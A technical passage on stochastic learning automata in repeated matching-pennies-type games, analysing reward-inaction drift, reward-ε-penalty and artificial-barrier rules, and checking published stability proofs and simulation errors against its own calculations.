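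Once p is much smaller than θ, the average change in p no longer describes a typical run. If θ = 0.001, p = 0.00001 and B nearly always plays its first action, then action 1 is the better choice for A, and p grows on average by 0.0000000025 per round. In 35 per cent of rounds, A wins with action 2 and p shrinks by a thousandth of its value. About six times in a million rounds, A wins with action 1 and p jumps a hundredfold, to roughly 0.001. So p shrinks in nearly all runs, and the average growth comes entirely from the few in which it jumps.

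The jump may never come. Action 2 wins at least 35 per cent of the time whatever B does, and each win multiplies p by 1 − θ. The chances of playing action 1 in each later round add up to at most p/(0.35θ), which is 0.029 for the numbers above. So with probability at least 97 per cent, A never plays action 1 again, even though p approaches zero without reaching it.

At any learning rate, both players also eventually lock in to a single action each with probability one. From any point in the square, there is some chance that each player uses only their currently favoured action from then on, because every action in the running game wins some of the time, each win makes a deviation less likely, and the chances of deviating add up to a finite number. This chance has a positive lower bound that is the same at every point, so the players can't avoid locking in forever. The bound is extremely small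 when θ is small, so the drift determines how long locking in takes.

### The corner they end up in

When one player has locked in an action, the other faces an unchanging environment. There a reward-inaction learner with a small θ very probably finds the better action, unless it is already close to the wrong edge itself. In the running game this gives four likely endings:

| Player that locks in first | Its action | Better reply of the other player | Share of rounds A wins |
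|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | action 2 | 20% |
| A | 2 | action 1 | 35% |
| B | 1 | action 1 | 60% |
| B | 2 | action 2 | 90% |

None of these corners is an equilibrium. The value of the game to A is 49.5 per cent, and in every row the player that locked in first wins less often than it would at the mixed equilibrium. For example, if the jammer settles on channel 2, the transmitter moves to channel 1 for good. The jammer then wins 35 per cent of rounds. It could win 60 per cent by switching to channel 1, but it no longer tries that channel, so it can't learn that switching is better.

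Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit Börgers and Sarin with showing that learners whose step size never shrinks can end up at a pair of pure strategies that is not an equilibrium. They remark that "more or less anything is possible" unless the step size shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds played.

Occasional experimentation does not by itself bring back the mixed equilibrium. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, studied Cross's rule with a small tremble: with probability λ, a player ignores its strategy and picks an action uniformly at random. If all payoffs are positive, the long-run distribution concentrates on the pure strategy pairs as λ goes to zero with the step size held fixed. This holds for any number of players and needs no other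 assumption about the game. The running game meets the condition when its payoffs are fixed values between 0.1 and 0.9, but not under strict reward-inaction, where a penalty counts as a payoff of zero, though the drift is the same in kind. The order of the limits matters. Artificial barriers, which keep every probability away from zero and one, rely on holding the experimentation fixed and shrinking the learning rate instead.

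### A published run without barriers

Yazidi and colleagues ran the plain rule on the running game to show why barriers are necessary. They plotted the path of the two strategies for a reported learning rate of θ = 0.00001. The plot could not show whether a probability was exactly 1 or just very close to it, so they also checked the log and found that the probabilities had become exactly 1 after about 6,798,000 rounds. In theory this should happen only in the limit, and they attributed it to the machine's limited precision, which rounded the probabilities up.

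Rounding can explain the word "exactly", because the usual double-precision format stores a number within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of one as one, but it can't explain how a probability got that close so soon. At θ = 0.00001, 1/θ² is ten billion rounds, and the run ended after less than a thousandth of that. The players complete a little over two circuits in 6.8 million rounds. If they start at p = q = 0.5, H should fall by about 0.0003 on average over that time, give or take 0.01, but it has to fall by about 6 before the loop comes within θ of the edge p = 0. The players should still have been close to their first loop, with p between roughly 0.33 and 0.80.

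Counting rewards supports the same conclusion. At this learning rate, raising a probability from 0.5 to within rounding distance of one takes about 3.7 million rewards for the same action. Doing this for both players would take about 7.3 million, but 6.8 million rounds of a zero-sum game produce only 6.8 million rewards.

Starting near an edge or a corner could make the time much shorter, but the paper doesn't give the run's starting point. The learning rate may also be misstated. For the plot that averages 1,000 runs with barriers, the text gives θ = 0.01 in one place and θ = 0.001 in another, and the caption points to the settings of a plot made with θ = 0.00001. At θ = 0.001, the run without barriers would be unsurprising. H would then have to fall by about 3.3 for the loop to come within θ of the edge. That would take about 6.6 million rounds at the slow rate near the equilibrium, and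 fewer once the drift speeds up.

That is a guess from the arithmetic, which the paper neither confirms nor rules out. Yazidi and colleagues kept the figure of 6,798,000 and the conflicting settings in the 2021 journal version. The run illustrates that the plain rule ends in a corner, but it is poor evidence of how long this takes at θ = 0.00001.

### Noise in a wider family of rules

The drift also occurs in learning rules other than automata. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) studied how random shocks affect play under "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules that includes the replicator equation. Under these rules, each player keeps a cumulative payoff score for every action and turns the scores into probabilities, with a penalty term that discourages extreme strategies. They added the shocks to the scores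 in continuous time.

They proved that in any game, at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time and keeps doing so forever. Play can settle only at pure Nash equilibria, so it never settles in a matching-pennies game. For a class of games that includes zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, they also showed that the average distance from the equilibrium, measured by a generalised form of the divergence used in H, grows without limit. As above, the noiseless motion keeps the distance constant, and the curvature of the distance function turns random shocks into a steady outward push.

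After the drift, the two models behave differently because their noise differs. In the model of Cauvin and colleagues, shocks hit the score of every action, including those the player almost never uses, and the strength of the shocks never falls below a fixed level. A neglected action can therefore recover by luck. Play wanders from near one pure strategy to near another, and in these games it does not stay at any corner or edge of the strategy space. An automaton's randomness comes from its own choices and rewards. It gets no information about an action it does not play, so once that action is rare enough, nothing revives it. The push also fades towards the boundary in the model of Cauvin and colleagues, while for the automata it grows until a player locks in.

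Cauvin and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on such details. They compare their model with an older one in which players imitate one another in pairs and noise does not affect the average change in the probabilities. In the older model, enough noise makes every pure strategy stable in any game. The reward-inaction rule is similar in that its expected increment is exactly the replicator term, and it can also come to rest at any corner.

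In all these cases the average motion does not counter the drift. It partly does in strongly monotone games, where the players' own payoffs pull them towards a single equilibrium. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025), a companion analysis of games with continuous action spaces, finds that noise in these games still pushes outwards persistently, but the pull partly offsets it.

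## Adding a small reaction to penalties

Under reward-inaction, the average motion has no tendency to return to the mixed equilibrium, so random steps carry the players away from it. Viswanathan and Narendra (1974) saw an early sign of this in *Games of Stochastic Automata*, which studied zero-sum games between automata whose rules, like reward-inaction, come as close as desired to the best action in an unchanging environment. The automata achieved the value of the game when it had a pure equilibrium, but otherwise the simulated payoff oscillated about the value.

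Closed loops would produce this pattern. In a zero-sum game, A's win probability is V + L(p − p_opt)(q − q_opt), where V is the value of the game. The product changes sign whenever p crosses p_opt or q crosses q_opt, so A's win probability rises above V and falls below it twice in every circuit.

If the players also react slightly to the rounds they lose, their average motion turns inwards, toward the mixed equilibrium, and they can stay near it.

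### The reward-penalty rule

After a reward, the new rule does the same as before. After a penalty, the action just taken loses a small fraction of its probability to the other action. The penalty ratio ε is the size of this step divided by the size of the step after a reward. For player A:

- penalty after action 1: p becomes p − εθp
- penalty after action 2: p becomes p + εθ(1 − p)

B updates q the same way. Setting ε = 0 recovers reward-inaction. Setting ε = 1 makes both steps equal, which gives the linear reward-penalty rule, L_R-P. With a small positive ε, the rule is called L_R-εP, for "linear reward-ε-penalty".

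Narendra and Thathachar call L_R-P the earliest known scheme and credit the early studies of it mainly to Bush and Mosteller and to Varsavskij and Vorontsova. Chandrasekaran and Shen later applied it to automata playing games.

In the running game at p = q = 0.5 with θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, if A plays action 1, B plays action 2 and B wins, reward-inaction changes only q, from 0.5 to 0.45. With the small reaction to penalties, p also changes, from 0.5 to 0.495. One player loses each round of a zero-sum game, so both strategies now change in every round.

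The corners of the square are no longer absorbing. If A is certain to play action 1, its next loss lowers p from 1 to 1 − εθ, so A can play action 2 again. This requires only that every action sometimes loses. In the running game, A loses 40 per cent of rounds at the corner (1, 1) and B loses the other 60 per cent, so neither stays there for long.

### How penalties change the average motion

Let a1 and a2 be A's chances of a reward with its first and second actions at the current q. In the running game, a1 = 0.2 + 0.4q and a2 = 0.9 − 0.55q. Rewards contribute the replicator term p(1 − p)(a1 − a2), as before. Penalties add two terms:

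- A plays action 1 and loses with probability p(1 − a1), and p then falls by εθp.
- A plays action 2 and loses with probability (1 − p)(1 − a2), and p then rises by εθ(1 − p).

Together they give an expected change in p of θW1, with

W1 = p(1 − p)(a1 − a2) + ε[(1 − p)²(1 − a2) − p²(1 − a1)].

The squares arise because p is both the chance of playing the action and the size of the step. W2 has the same form, with q in place of p and B's reward probabilities b1 = 0.65 − 0.25p and b2 = 0.1 + 0.7p in place of a1 and a2.

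At the mixed equilibrium, both of A's actions win with probability V, so the replicator term is zero and the bracket becomes (1 − V)(1 − 2p_opt). This is negative when p_opt is above one half and positive when it is below. A player that uses one action more often also loses with it more often, and each loss lowers that action's probability by a larger amount. Penalties therefore pull each player towards playing its two actions equally often.

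This pull can damp the circling because, unlike the payoff advantage, it depends on the player's own probability. But it also shifts the stationary point, because the expected change in p at the mixed equilibrium is no longer zero unless p_opt is 0.5.

### Equal steps settle in the wrong place

With ε = 1, W1 simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − a2) − p(1 − a1). This expression is zero when A receives penalties equally often from its two actions.

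That is a poor target even against an opponent that never changes. Suppose B always plays its first action, so that A wins 60 per cent of rounds with action 1 and 35 per cent with action 2. The penalty probabilities are 0.4 and 0.65, and p averages 0.65/1.05, or 0.62, so A wins 50.5 per cent of rounds. It would win 47.5 per cent by choosing at random and 60 per cent by always playing action 1.

Narendra and Thathachar call a learner "expedient" if it does better than random choice. They point out that, for a single automaton, ignoring penalties improves L_R-P from an expedient rule to one that comes as close to optimal as desired.

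In the running game, the two conditions for equal penalties are

- p = (0.1 + 0.55q)/(0.9 + 0.15q)
- q = (0.9 − 0.7p)/(1.25 − 0.45p)

and they meet at p = 0.420, q = 0.571, far from the equilibrium at (0.579, 0.737). There, A wins 58.6 per cent of the time with action 2 and only 42.8 per cent with action 1, yet it still plays action 1 in 42 per cent of rounds. Each action brings A a penalty in 24 per cent of all rounds. A wins 52 per cent overall, so B does worse than at the mixed equilibrium.

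The eigenvalues of the matrix of partial derivatives at this point are −1.02 ± 0.46i, so the point is stable and a displacement from it shrinks to roughly a third of its size within 1/θ rounds. Two L_R-P automata therefore settle quickly near the wrong strategies. The error disappears only when p_opt and q_opt are both 0.5, as in ordinary matching pennies, so it doesn't appear in simulations of that game.

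### A small penalty step brings the point back

If ε is small, the penalty term is small too, and a slight payoff advantage is enough to balance it. The stationary point then lies close to the mixed equilibrium. To first order in ε, its coordinates in a zero-sum game are

- p = p_opt + εV(1 − 2q_opt)/(L q_opt(1 − q_opt))
- q = q_opt − ε(1 − V)(1 − 2p_opt)/(L p_opt(1 − p_opt))

For the running game this gives p = 0.5789 − 1.27ε and q = 0.7368 + 0.34ε. The values in the table below come from solving the full equations instead of using this approximation.

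| Penalty ratio ε | Stationary p | Stationary q | A's win probability there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.571 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.611 | 0.515 |
| 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.726 | 0.496 |
| 0.01 | 0.566 | 0.740 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.578 | 0.737 | 0.495 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.737 | 0.495 |

Halving the penalty step from ε = 1 to ε = 0.5 hardly helps, and p moves slightly further from its target. As ε shrinks, the payoff gets close to the value of the game, V, well before the strategies get close to equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, p is still off by 0.11, but A's win probability is within about 0.001 of V, because the difference is only 0.95 times the product of the two players' errors. A payoff close to V is therefore weak evidence that the players have found the equilibrium.

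In the formulas, the error in p comes from B's penalties, not A's. B's penalties pull q down from 0.737 towards one half. For q to stay still, B's first action must have a slightly higher expected payoff than its second, which happens only if A plays action 1 with probability slightly below p_opt. In the same way, A's penalties pull p down, and q must rise slightly to compensate. If only A used a smaller ε, B would come closer to the equilibrium but A would not, to first order.

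### From closed loops to an inward spiral

At the mixed equilibrium, the partial derivatives of W1 with respect to p and of W2 with respect to q were both zero under reward-inaction. To see what penalties add, differentiate the bracket in W1 with respect to p. This gives −2(1 − p)(1 − a2) − 2p(1 − a1), and at the equilibrium, where a1 and a2 both equal V, it is −2(1 − V). B loses with probability V there, so its bracket gives −2V. The diagonal entries of the matrix are therefore

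- ∂W1/∂p = −2ε(1 − V)
- ∂W2/∂q = −2εV

The diagonal entries of the Jacobian add up to −2ε in every zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium. The off-diagonal entries change only by amounts of order ε, so they keep their opposite signs and the determinant stays positive. Because the trace is negative and the determinant is positive, the rest point is stable. The eigenvalues are still complex when ε is small, so the players' strategies keep circling the rest point, but each circuit is smaller than the last.

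These entries hold at (p_opt, q_opt), but the actual stationary point lies a distance of order ε away. There the replicator term adds a contribution of the same order, which always increases the damping. To first order, A's entry at the stationary point is −ε(1 − V) multiplied by [p_opt² + (1 − p_opt)²]/(p_opt(1 − p_opt)), a factor of at least 2. For the running game, the two entries are −1.06ε and −1.56ε, so displacements shrink at a rate of 1.31ε per unit of τ, instead of the ε from the simpler calculation. Each circuit of about 30 units removes a third of the displacement with ε = 0.01, but only 4 per cent with ε = 0.001.

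The players spiral in from any starting point. In a zero-sum game of matching-pennies type, where every action sometimes wins and sometimes loses, W1 is positive at p = 0, negative at p = 1 and quadratic in between for any given q, so it is zero at exactly one p. With the actions labelled as in the running game, L is positive, and that p rises as q rises, while the q at which W2 is zero falls as p rises. The two curves therefore cross only once, so the square has only one stationary point.

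Once W1 and W2 are divided by p(1 − p)q(1 − q), the replicator part of W1 no longer depends on p, and the penalty part always falls as p rises. The same holds for W2 and q, so Dulac's criterion also rules out closed loops. With no closed loops and the average motion pointing inwards along every edge, the motion must converge to the stationary point. This holds for every positive ε, but convergence is very slow when ε is tiny.

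### What Lakshmivarahan and Narendra proved

Lakshmivarahan and Narendra used L_R-εP to extend the theory to games without a pure equilibrium, in *Learning Algorithms for Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (1982). An earlier result of theirs, in a 1981 paper with the same main title, had covered only pure equilibria. Lakshmivarahan sets out the general theorem in his 1981 book chapter as well. Its assumptions are that

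- both players use L_R-εP,
- both use the same reward step and the same penalty step, and
- the penalty step is very small compared with the reward step.

Under these assumptions, each player's expected mixed strategy comes as close to the optimal one as desired in the long run, whether or not the game has a pure equilibrium. To bring the expected p within 0.01 of p_opt, for example, one must first choose ε small enough that the stationary point is well within that distance of p_opt, and then choose θ small enough that the average over runs stays near the stationary point.

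According to Yazidi and colleagues, the proof rests on Norman's theorem. Reward-inaction does not meet the theorem's long-run condition, but L_R-εP does, because its expected increment has a single zero and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts.

Lu and Schwartz (2011), in *Decentralized Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, object that the theorem concerns only the expected strategies and that the 1982 paper did not prove convergence of the strategies themselves. They describe the theorem correctly. Expected strategies can be very misleading when runs end in different corners, but that doesn't happen here because the players can't get stuck in a corner. Norman's theorem also limits the variance to order θ, so with a small θ both strategies should be near the stationary point in nearly all rounds. A fixed θ rules out any stronger result, as it did for reward-inaction.

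However, Lu and Schwartz state the condition on the steps too loosely, requiring only that the penalty step be smaller than the reward step. The running game meets that requirement at ε = 0.5, but its stationary point is still 0.17 away from p_opt. The ratio of the penalty step to the reward step has to be close to zero, as Lakshmivarahan makes clear.

The assumption that both players use the same steps seems less important. If A and B had different learning rates and penalty ratios, there would still be one stationary point and no closed loops, and the point would be close to the equilibrium as long as both ratios were small. Equal steps simplify the proof, but nobody could enforce them in a contest between a jammer and a transmitter.

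### More actions and other payoffs

With more than two actions, a rule has to specify where the probability goes after a penalty. In Lu and Schwartz's version, the strategy moves a small fraction of the way towards an even split among the other actions. Suppose a player has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, loses with its first action and uses a penalty step of 0.1. The new probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

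Yazidi and colleagues credit Papavassilopoulos's *Learning algorithms for repeated bimatrix Nash games with incomplete information* (1989) with extending the 1982 scheme beyond two actions. In a bimatrix game, each player has a separate payoff matrix. Papavassilopoulos studied players who know neither matrix and showed that algorithms already known to work in zero-sum games and in team games, where all players share one payoff, can also perform well in bimatrix games. The players' strategies converge to the ones they would have computed with full knowledge of the game, or to a neighbourhood of them, even if the players don't know they are in a game and simply try to maximise their own output.

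Xing and Chandramouli (2008), in *Stochastic Learning Solution for Distributed Discrete Power Control Game*, applied such learning to wireless networks. Each terminal chooses its transmission power from a finite list of levels. More power helps its own signal through but uses more energy and interferes more with the other terminals. A terminal's payoff is the number of bits received per joule, and it sees only its own payoff. Xing and Chandramouli modeled this as an N-player game that isn't zero-sum and proposed two algorithms by which terminals adjust their probabilities of choosing each level. They used an equivalent differential equation to prove convergence to a stable Nash equilibrium, and also studied when there is more than one stable equilibrium and when there is only a mixed one. Yazidi and colleagues cite this work as the proof that L_R-εP extends to games that are not zero-sum.

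Work by Papavassilopoulos and by Xing and Chandramouli analyzes learning automata in games that are neither zero-sum nor of identical interest. The claim in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) that the analysis has been restricted to those two classes is therefore too strong.

The power-control result requires a stable equilibrium, and a small penalty does not make every mixed equilibrium stable. In a 2x2 game with two matrices, the diagonal entries at the mixed equilibrium become −2ε(1 − V_A) and −2ε(1 − V_B), where V_A and V_B are the two players' win probabilities there. In matching-pennies games this again turns the loops into inward spirals, but in coordination games it doesn't unless ε is large. In the earlier example, with win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the eigenvalue that drives the players away from p = q = 0.5 was 0.3.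 Penalties reduce it to 0.3 − 0.7ε, which stays positive until ε reaches about 0.43. With a smaller ε, the players can still leave the mixed equilibrium for one of the pure ones. Equal steps for reward and penalty would instead hold them at p = q = 0.5, where each wins only half the time.

### How much tuning the rule needs

Yazidi and colleagues propose artificial barriers as an alternative and argue that their rule reaches the same goal as L_R-εP "with much less parameter tuning", but they don't run the two rules side by side. The number of parameters doesn't support their claim, since each rule has two. L_R-εP has θ and ε, and the barrier rule has θ and the barrier p_min.

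Players who don't know the payoffs can't work out how small ε must be, because the error it causes depends on the game. In the running game, keeping both probabilities within 0.01 of the equilibrium requires ε below about 0.008. The game on which Hassan and colleagues tested their rule has its mixed equilibrium at (0.6667, 0.3333) and smaller payoff differences, so penalties move the stationary point further from equilibrium. That point lies at about p = 0.6667 − 2.11ε and q = 0.3333 − 2.67ε, and the same accuracy requires ε below about 0.004. The error also grows without limit as a mixed equilibrium approaches the edge of the square.

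A very small ε is safe, but it slows convergence. The inward pull is proportional to ε and the outward push from random steps is not, so a smaller ε also requires a smaller θ to keep the scatter around the stationary point from growing. The number of rounds needed to spiral in is proportional to 1/(εθ), so halving the error by halving both ε and θ takes about four times as many rounds. In the running example, a displacement shrinks by a factor of e in about 76,000 rounds with ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.001, and in about 305,000 rounds with both halved.

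The barrier rule has the same problem. In the expected increment that Yazidi and colleagues derive for it, p_min acts almost like ε. It pulls each player's action probabilities towards one half, which shifts the stationary point by an amount that depends on the unknown payoffs.

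## Keeping probabilities away from zero and one

Under plain reward-inaction, each reward for action 1 moves p a fraction θ of the way towards one, so p can get so close to one that A never tries action 2 again. Yazidi and colleagues change only where the steps are heading. They choose a small limit p_min, set p_max = 1 − p_min, and use these two values as targets in place of zero and one. For player A:

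- reward after action 1: p becomes p + θ(p_max − p)
- reward after action 2: p becomes p + θ(p_min − p)
- penalty after either action: p stays as it is

B treats q in the same way. If p and q start between p_min and p_max, they stay there.

With θ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01, a reward for action 1 raises p from 0.5 to 0.549, where the plain rule would give 0.55. At p = 0.99, another reward for action 1 changes nothing. A still plays action 2 in one round in a hundred, though, and a reward for that action lowers p to 0.892.

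The name "artificial barriers" comes from the 1980s, when Oommen used barriers for the opposite purpose. He took automata that would otherwise never lock in and made their probabilities stay at zero or one once they came close enough.

The barrier rule is equivalent to the plain rule with some random play added. Let x = (p − p_min)/(1 − 2p_min), which runs from zero to one as p runs from p_min to p_max. The updates then become x + θ(1 − x) after a reward for action 1 and x − θx after a reward for action 2, which is ordinary reward-inaction. A plays action 1 with probability p_min + (1 − 2p_min)x, which is the same as picking an action at random in a fraction 2p_min of rounds and playing action 1 with probability x in the rest. Barriers therefore amount to the tremble that Chasparis studied, with λ = 2p_min. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*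 says that its automata differ from reward-inaction by having such a perturbation, and barriers remove that difference.

### One stationary point, slightly off target

Let a1 and a2 again be A's chances of a reward with its first and second actions at the current q. A wins with action 1 in a fraction p·a1 of rounds, and p then changes by θ(1 − p) − θp_min. It wins with action 2 in a fraction (1 − p)a2 of rounds, and p then changes by −θp + θp_min. Adding the two gives an expected change in p of θW1, with

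W1 = p(1 − p)(a1 − a2) − p_min[p·a1 − (1 − p)a2].

The first term is the replicator term. The second pulls p towards the value at which A is rewarded equally often for each action. If A is indifferent between its actions, that value is one half, so barriers pull in the same direction as penalties. W2 has the same form, with q, b1 and b2.

The barrier rule has one stationary point in a matching-pennies game, where the plain rule had five. At p = 0, W1 equals p_min·a2, which is positive, and at p = 1 it equals −p_min·a1, which is negative. For a given q, W1 is quadratic in p, so it is zero at exactly one p between 0 and 1. That p depends only on the ratio a1/a2 and rises with it. In the running game the ratio rises with q, so A's zero does too. By the same reasoning, B's zero falls as p rises, so the two curves can cross only once. The argument does not require p_min to be small or the game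 to be zero-sum.

The published proofs show less than this. The four corners and the mixed equilibrium all solve the equations obtained by letting p_min go to zero. The proofs conclude from this that the stationary point approaches the mixed equilibrium, but the argument does not rule out that it approaches a corner instead.

At the stationary point, p(1 − p)(a1 − a2) equals p_min[p·a1 − (1 − p)a2], which is less than p_min·p·a1. Dividing by p gives (1 − p)(a1 − a2) < p_min·a1. The left side is A's gain from always playing action 1, so that gain is less than p_min. The same holds for A's other action and for B. As p_min shrinks to zero, the possible gains vanish, so the stationary point must approach a Nash equilibrium, and a matching-pennies game has only one.

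For small p_min, setting W1 and W2 to zero gives the distance from the equilibrium. To first order in a zero-sum game,

- p = p_opt − p_min(1 − V)(2q_opt − 1)/(L q_opt(1 − q_opt))
- q = q_opt + p_min·V(2p_opt − 1)/(L p_opt(1 − p_opt))

In the running game this is p = 0.5789 − 1.30p_min and q = 0.7368 + 0.34p_min. The formulas are the same as for a small reaction to penalties, but with V and 1 − V exchanged, because barriers act in the rounds a player wins and penalties in the rounds it loses. V is close to one half here, so the two rules produce almost equal errors. As before, each player's error comes from the pull on its opponent, and the errors disappear when both equilibrium probabilities are one half.

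Here, p_min must be below about 0.0075 to keep both probabilities within 0.01 of the equilibrium. The automata cannot reach an equilibrium in which either probability is less than p_min away from zero or one.

### Predicted and published errors

Both barrier papers report errors for runs of five million rounds, measured on the averages over the last tenth of each run. Yazidi and colleagues use the running game. Hassan and colleagues use their own game, the general-sum game in the table below, whose equilibrium is (0.6667, 0.3333). The first-order offsets for this game are −1.22p_min in p and −2.33p_min in q.

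The papers combine the errors in p and q into a single number without giving the formula. It appears to be the root mean square. In a game with a pure equilibrium at (1, 0), Hassan and colleagues place the stationary point for p_max = 0.99 at (0.917, 0.040). Its root-mean-square error is 0.0651, which matches the error in their table for the smaller of their two learning rates. The predictions below assume this formula and use the full equations for the stationary point.

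| Game | p_max | Predicted error | Published, θ = 0.001 | Published, θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 |
| Running game | 0.995 | 0.0048 | 0.0054 | 0.0038 |
| Running game | 0.990 | 0.0098 | 0.0093 | 0.0097 |
| General-sum game | 0.998 | 0.0037 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |
| General-sum game | 0.995 | 0.0093 | 0.0117 | 0.0079 |
| General-sum game | 0.990 | 0.0185 | 0.0177 | 0.0203 |

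At p_max = 0.99 the offset accounts for nearly all of the error, and making the steps ten times smaller does not reduce it. The single error figure understates player A's error in the running game. The stationary point there is (0.5654, 0.7397), so p is off by 0.0135 and q by only 0.0028.

At p_max = 0.999 the published errors are about twice the prediction. A barrier that close to one has a weak restoring effect, so at θ = 0.0001 a displacement shrinks by only about half over the whole run. The averages are then taken over less than two circuits of a loop that is still shrinking. At θ = 0.001 the run has time to settle, and the remaining error is scatter from the larger steps.

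Averages over time cannot show that the strategies settle, because strategies that keep circling a point have the same average as strategies that settle there. Plots of single runs are better evidence. With p_max = 0.99 and θ = 0.00001, thirty million rounds contain about ten circuits in the running game. Each circuit should remove a third of the remaining displacement, leaving about 2 per cent at the end. Yazidi and colleagues plot such a run and report oscillations that die down. Hassan and colleagues find the same in their game, and their run resembles the solution of the differential equation, which they plot separately.

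### Testing the stability proof

Both papers argue for stability from the partial derivatives of W. At the mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game these are

- ∂W1/∂p = −2p_min·V
- ∂W1/∂q = (1 − 2p_min) p_opt(1 − p_opt)L
- ∂W2/∂p = −(1 − 2p_min) q_opt(1 − q_opt)L
- ∂W2/∂q = −2p_min(1 − V)

The stationary point is not exactly at the mixed equilibrium. The proofs use the equilibrium anyway, on the grounds that terms weighted by p_min can be ignored when p_min is small. But the first and last derivatives, which are the diagonal entries of the matrix, consist entirely of such terms. However small they are, these two entries provide the only damping in the scheme. Without them, the trace is zero, the matrix is that of the plain rule, and the players circle forever.

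Moving from the mixed equilibrium to the true stationary point also changes the diagonal entries by amounts proportional to p_min, the largest correction the proof can neglect. This change always helps convergence. In the running game, the entries become −1.04p_min and −1.60p_min, compared with −0.99p_min and −1.01p_min from the formulas above. A displacement therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.32p_min per unit of τ.

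Both papers also conclude that the matrix is negative definite. The signs of the trace and determinant do not establish this, and it is false for the running game at the published settings. A negative definite matrix would make every displacement start shrinking immediately. But if p and q are displaced by the same small amount in the running game with p_min = 0.01, the rate of change of the squared distance is proportional to the sum of the four entries, −0.0099 + 0.2269 − 0.1805 − 0.0101 = +0.026, so the distance grows at first.

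This is because the loops are slightly oval, with p swinging about 12 per cent more widely than q, so a pair spiralling inwards still moves away from the centre during part of each circuit. In this game the matrix becomes negative definite only when p_min exceeds about 0.023, but every setting in the published table has p_min of 0.01 or less. The claim also fails in the general-sum game at p_min = 0.01.

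The general-sum proof also mistakenly reuses the zero-sum simplification of the off-diagonal entries, which relies on the two payoff matrices adding to one. For the paper's game, the simplification gives ∂W1/∂q = −0.0667 + 0.1333p_min, but the correct value is −0.0667 + 0.2333p_min. Both are negative for small p_min, so the mistake does not affect the argument.

Stability still holds because the signs of the trace and determinant are enough to guarantee it. Convergence from all other starting points follows by the same argument as for penalties. After division by p(1 − p)q(1 − q), the barrier part of W1 also decreases in p, and the barrier part of W2 decreases in q.

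The last step of the proof, from the average motion to actual runs, needs more care. The version of Norman's theorem that both papers quote covers a process on a line, whereas (p, q) moves in a square. Bauer and colleagues state it for any number of dimensions, though only over a finite time, and their proof contains an argument that extends it:

1. Choose a small region around the stationary point and a probability, say 99 per cent.
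2. The average motion brings every starting point into the region within some time T and keeps it there.
3. If θ is small enough, a run follows the average motion closely for T/θ rounds. Wherever it starts, it is then inside the region with a probability of at least 99 per cent.
4. Since the starting point does not matter, the same is true T/θ rounds after any later round.

In each round from T/θ onwards, the pair is therefore inside the region with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Bauer and colleagues state a weaker proposition, that the process returns to the region infinitely often, which would be compatible with rare visits. The argument also applies to the barrier rule, because its steps are bounded and its stationary point attracts the whole square. So p and q themselves, not just their expected values, end up close to the stationary point in nearly all rounds.

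This depends on fixing p_min first and then making θ small enough for that value. Chasparis's result that play concentrates on pure strategies applies to the reverse order, so it doesn't contradict the barrier theorems even though the rule is the same.

### Payoffs between zero and one

In many applications a player receives a graded payoff, such as a data rate, instead of the simple reward or penalty that the rules so far assume. Hassan and colleagues extend the barrier rule to payoffs u between zero and one by multiplying the step by u. After action 1, p becomes p + θu(p_max − p), and after action 2 it becomes p + θu(p_min − p). When p_min = 0, this is Cross's rule.

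As with Cross's rule, the average motion stays the same, so the stationary point, its offset and the damping do not change. The convergence argument also carries over, so the paper omits it.

In simulations of all three types of game, with p_max = 0.99 and θ = 0.0001, the graded version followed the solutions of the differential equation. Hassan and colleagues observed that it converged more slowly than the version with plain rewards, and they doubled the number of rounds to two million. As they point out, the differential equation is the same for both versions, so the average motion does not explain the difference in speed. The versions differ only in their random scatter.

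Graded payoffs also expose a weakness of the barrier pull, which is that adding a constant to a player's payoffs changes its strength. If A receives an extra 0.1 in every round of the running game, whatever either player does, both players' incentives and the equilibrium stay the same. But A's average payoff at the equilibrium rises from 0.495 to 0.595, which increases the barrier term and raises the offset in q from 0.34p_min to 0.41p_min.

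### Mutation in place of a barrier

Evolutionary biologists had an equation for the barrier rule's average motion before anyone wrote down the rule. In the replicator equation, offspring always inherit their parent's type. The replicator-mutator equation lets a fraction μ of them turn into another type. For two types with shares p and 1 − p and payoffs a1 and a2, the first type loses μp·a1 to mutation and gains μ(1 − p)a2, so its share changes at the rate

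p(1 − p)(a1 − a2) − μ[p·a1 − (1 − p)a2].

This is W1 with μ in place of p_min.

Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, wanted a form that does not change when every type receives the same extra payoff. They added such a background payoff and let it grow without limit while mutation became rare in proportion. The result, for two actions, is

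dp/dτ = p(1 − p)(a1 − a2) + M(c − p),

where M is the strength of mutation and c, between zero and one, is the share of mutants that become type 1. With c = 0.5, mutation pulls p towards one half with a force that depends only on p.

The stability analysis is simple because the mutation term only subtracts M from each diagonal entry of the matrix of partial derivatives. At any given point, this lowers the real part of both eigenvalues by exactly M. At the mixed equilibrium of a matching-pennies game, the real parts are zero without mutation, so any positive M makes them negative.

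In a coordination game, a small M does not stabilize the mixed equilibrium. If both players receive 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues at (0.5, 0.5) are +0.5 and −0.5 without mutation, and with mutation one of them stays positive until M reaches 0.5.

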